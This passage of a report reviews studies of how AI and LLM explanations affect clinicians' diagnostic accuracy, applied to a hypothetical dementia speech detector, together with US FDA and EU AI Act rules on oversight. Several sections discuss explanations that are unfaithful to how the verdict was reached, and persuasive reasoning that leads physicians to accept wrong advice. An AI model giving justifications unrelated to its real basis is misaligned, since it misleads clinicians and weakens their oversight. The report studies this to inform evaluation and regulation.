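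Jabbour and colleagues report that accurate predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not prevent that harm. They were visual, so written ones might have made the bias easier or harder to notice.

Visual explanations may also add little when the AI's advice is mostly good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

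### Wrong advice from language models

Advice from LLMs can mislead even doctors trained to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

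Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If it did not affect scores in the other three, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases with errors. Participants did not have to follow the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias.

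The trial compared good advice with bad, so it can't show what explanations add. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an LLM's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

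That average combines two kinds of change. The table covers only decisions where the physician and the LLM had disagreed and one of them was right.

| Who was right at first | Physician saw support in a cited passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM | Switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Switched in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The physician | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

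When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

Quotations from a patient's speech have the same weakness. The invented description at the start of this report quotes "the thing" accurately, and a clinician could easily take that one vague phrase as support for the diagnosis.

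The evidence that cited passages caused the physicians to switch is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers didn't control which passages looked supportive, and physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more likely both to see a passage as supportive and to switch. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose testing this by pairing both right and wrong answers with evidence that supports the answer, contradicts it, or only matches its topic.

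### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best evidence for written explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan. One group had no help. The other three each received a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

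An explanation can improve clinicians' decisions, but its format matters. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five produced no clear benefit.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, 25% to 31% of those given alone, and 63% to 80% of those that came first in the list. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which they did 91% to 94% of the time with it and 81% to 90% without it.

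The quality of the reasoning made little difference. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 94% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 91% of the time if it didn't. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step (16 of the 20 cases, against 15), so the radiologists who saw those explanations got better advice. The benefit of step-by-step explanations remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it wasn't significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

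There is some direct evidence that a bad explanation can help people notice that an AI's verdict is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, describes cases in which both the reader and the AI were wrong at first. Readers shifted towards the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction.

Other favourable results are hard to apply because the advice was never wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only correct advice. When advice is always correct, anything that makes people trust it more will improve their accuracy.

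### Expertise and the order of opinions

Whether an explanation misleads someone may depend on how much they already know. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the team that scored speech with Claude) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs with the help of an image classifier. Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by GPT-4V. GPT-4V was explaining a prediction the classifier had already made, as LLMs do in some dementia systems.

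Lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The LLM's explanations changed their accuracy more than any other format did, in both directions:

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
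| Prediction and LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations rarely mentioned features that weren't in the photograph. More often, they applied an ambiguous criterion, such as asymmetry, to a mole that only partly met it. A description of speech can be wrong in the same way if it labels one slow start "word-finding difficulty".

Physicians had a harder task because they had to name the disease themselves. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation. LLM explanations helped them least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points. Predictions alone raised it by about eight points more, although that difference was not significant. The LLM explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This could be valuable in a memory clinic, where a doctor who knows that a case is uncertain can order another test.

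The physicians' resistance to wrong advice may be less impressive than it looks, because their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to give up. Xu, Hu and colleagues partly address this by giving 320 medical students the same task. The students relied on the AI more, which suggests that experience offers some protection.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which experience only partly protected 27 radiologists from being misled by a supposed AI. When it suggested the wrong category, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

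Whether clinicians see the explanation before or after making their own diagnosis also seems to matter. In the dermatology study, seeing an LLM explanation first raised by 19 points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right, though average final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu, Hu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. For a speech detector, that would mean listening to the recording and noting an opinion before opening the description. However, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did answer first, and many still gave up correct answers.

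### A screening example with 100 people

An explanation improves clinicians' decisions only if it helps them tell a detector's wrong verdicts from its right ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but does not necessarily help them recognize when the advice is wrong.

Suppose 100 people take a speech test and ten of them have dementia. A hypothetical detector flags eight of those ten and 18 of the 90 healthy people, and every verdict comes with a well-written description. The table compares three clinicians who decide whom to refer for further tests. All three accept the detector's "healthy" verdicts.

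| What the clinician does with the 26 flagged people | Patients referred (of 10) | Healthy people referred (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Share of referrals with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 8 | 18 | 80 | 31% |
| Rejects nine wrong verdicts and one right one | 7 | 9 | 88 | 44% |
| Rejects half of the verdicts at random | 4 | 9 | 85 | 31% |

The second clinician has used the descriptions well. Perhaps nine of the descriptions relied on informal words or on remarks the speaker never made. Nine healthy people avoid unnecessary tests, but one patient is missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the tests and how much the delay harms the patient.

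The third clinician can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones and misses six of the ten patients, yet makes more correct decisions than the first. Dementia is uncommon in this group, so rejecting more alarms automatically raises accuracy. Referring nobody would be correct for the 90 people without dementia. An experiment on screening should therefore report separately how often clinicians accept right verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones, as Chanda and colleagues did.

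Deferring to the AI can help in a trial but hurt in screening. The AI in the lay experiment was right about ten of every 12 photographs, so its LLM explanations raised average accuracy by (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or 7.7 points. Among the 26 flagged people in the example, only eight verdicts are right. If the same effects applied, average accuracy would change by (8 × 13.4 − 18 × 21.1) ÷ 26, a loss of about 10 points. Clinicians judging speech may behave differently from lay people judging moles, but a persuasive explanation is riskier when most alarms are false.

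The two patients whom the detector wrongly cleared are harder to identify, because a clinician would have to read 74 reassuring descriptions with equal suspicion to find them.

A direct warning may work better than a longer explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models detecting the error. The three LLMs in Peled-Cohen and colleagues' study tended to call fluent patients healthy, so the light might well be green when a detector wrongly calls such a patient healthy.

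### What US rules ask of an explanation

In the United States, an explanation can help to determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the regulator's current guidance on who qualifies. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) lists four conditions:

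- The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables those professionals to review the basis for the recommendations independently.

Under the law, the fourth condition is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. Software that fails any of the four conditions can still reach the market, but the FDA then regulates it as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

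A detector that takes audio would probably fail the first condition, because a recording is a signal. One that receives only a transcript is more likely to meet it, although other software may have to analyse the recording to produce the transcript. Home use is one of the most attractive uses of speech testing, but an app that gives results to patients at home would also fall outside the exemption, which covers only tools for professionals.

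Suppose a transcript-based detector meets the other conditions, and its description is true of the recording but had no influence on the verdict. On a literal reading, the detector fails the fourth condition. If the verdict came from the number of times the examiner spoke, a clinician who reviews the patient's vague pronouns is not reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

A manufacturer could reply that "basis" means the medical grounds for a recommendation, whatever the software computed. A clinician who has the transcript and an accurate list of symptoms can form an independent opinion, which is the law's purpose. This reading is reasonable for software that applies a published guideline, which anyone can check. It is much weaker for a detector that learned its own rules, because the clinician would be reviewing a separately assembled case for the verdict.

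The disclosures the FDA recommends would not expose the problem by themselves. According to Frier Levitt, they include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* also lists relevant information about the patient and anything known or unknown that bears on the recommendation. A manufacturer could supply all of this without testing whether swapping a description changes the verdict. The manufacturer of a scores-only detector can at least show the scores and weights that produced the verdict.

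### What EU rules ask

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Medical devices belong to the second group, so the later date would normally apply to a dementia detector.

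An unfaithful description may conflict with Article 13, because a clinician who mistakes it for the reason behind the verdict has misinterpreted the output. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by stating that the description did not influence the verdict. For Article 14, the description's usefulness matters more than its faithfulness. Even a faithful description would undermine oversight if it made clinicians less likely to reverse wrong verdicts, and only an experiment on their decisions could show whether it does.

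Companies that supply or use AI must already take steps to help their staff understand it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of AI training, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

Companies are also studying whether automatic speech measures make sense to clinicians. In *Establishing clinical interpretability of automatic speech assessments in Alzheimer's disease* (2025), Curcic, Nowenstein and colleagues, who include researchers at the drug company Novartis and the testing company Cambridge Cognition, recorded 48 Icelandic speakers to relate automatic measures to outcomes that matter to patients, such as fluency and word-finding difficulty. Such evidence bears on construct validity. A manufacturer that shows clinicians an LLM's description would also have to document how the description connects to the detector's verdict, and how often clinicians who read the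 description accept a wrong verdict.
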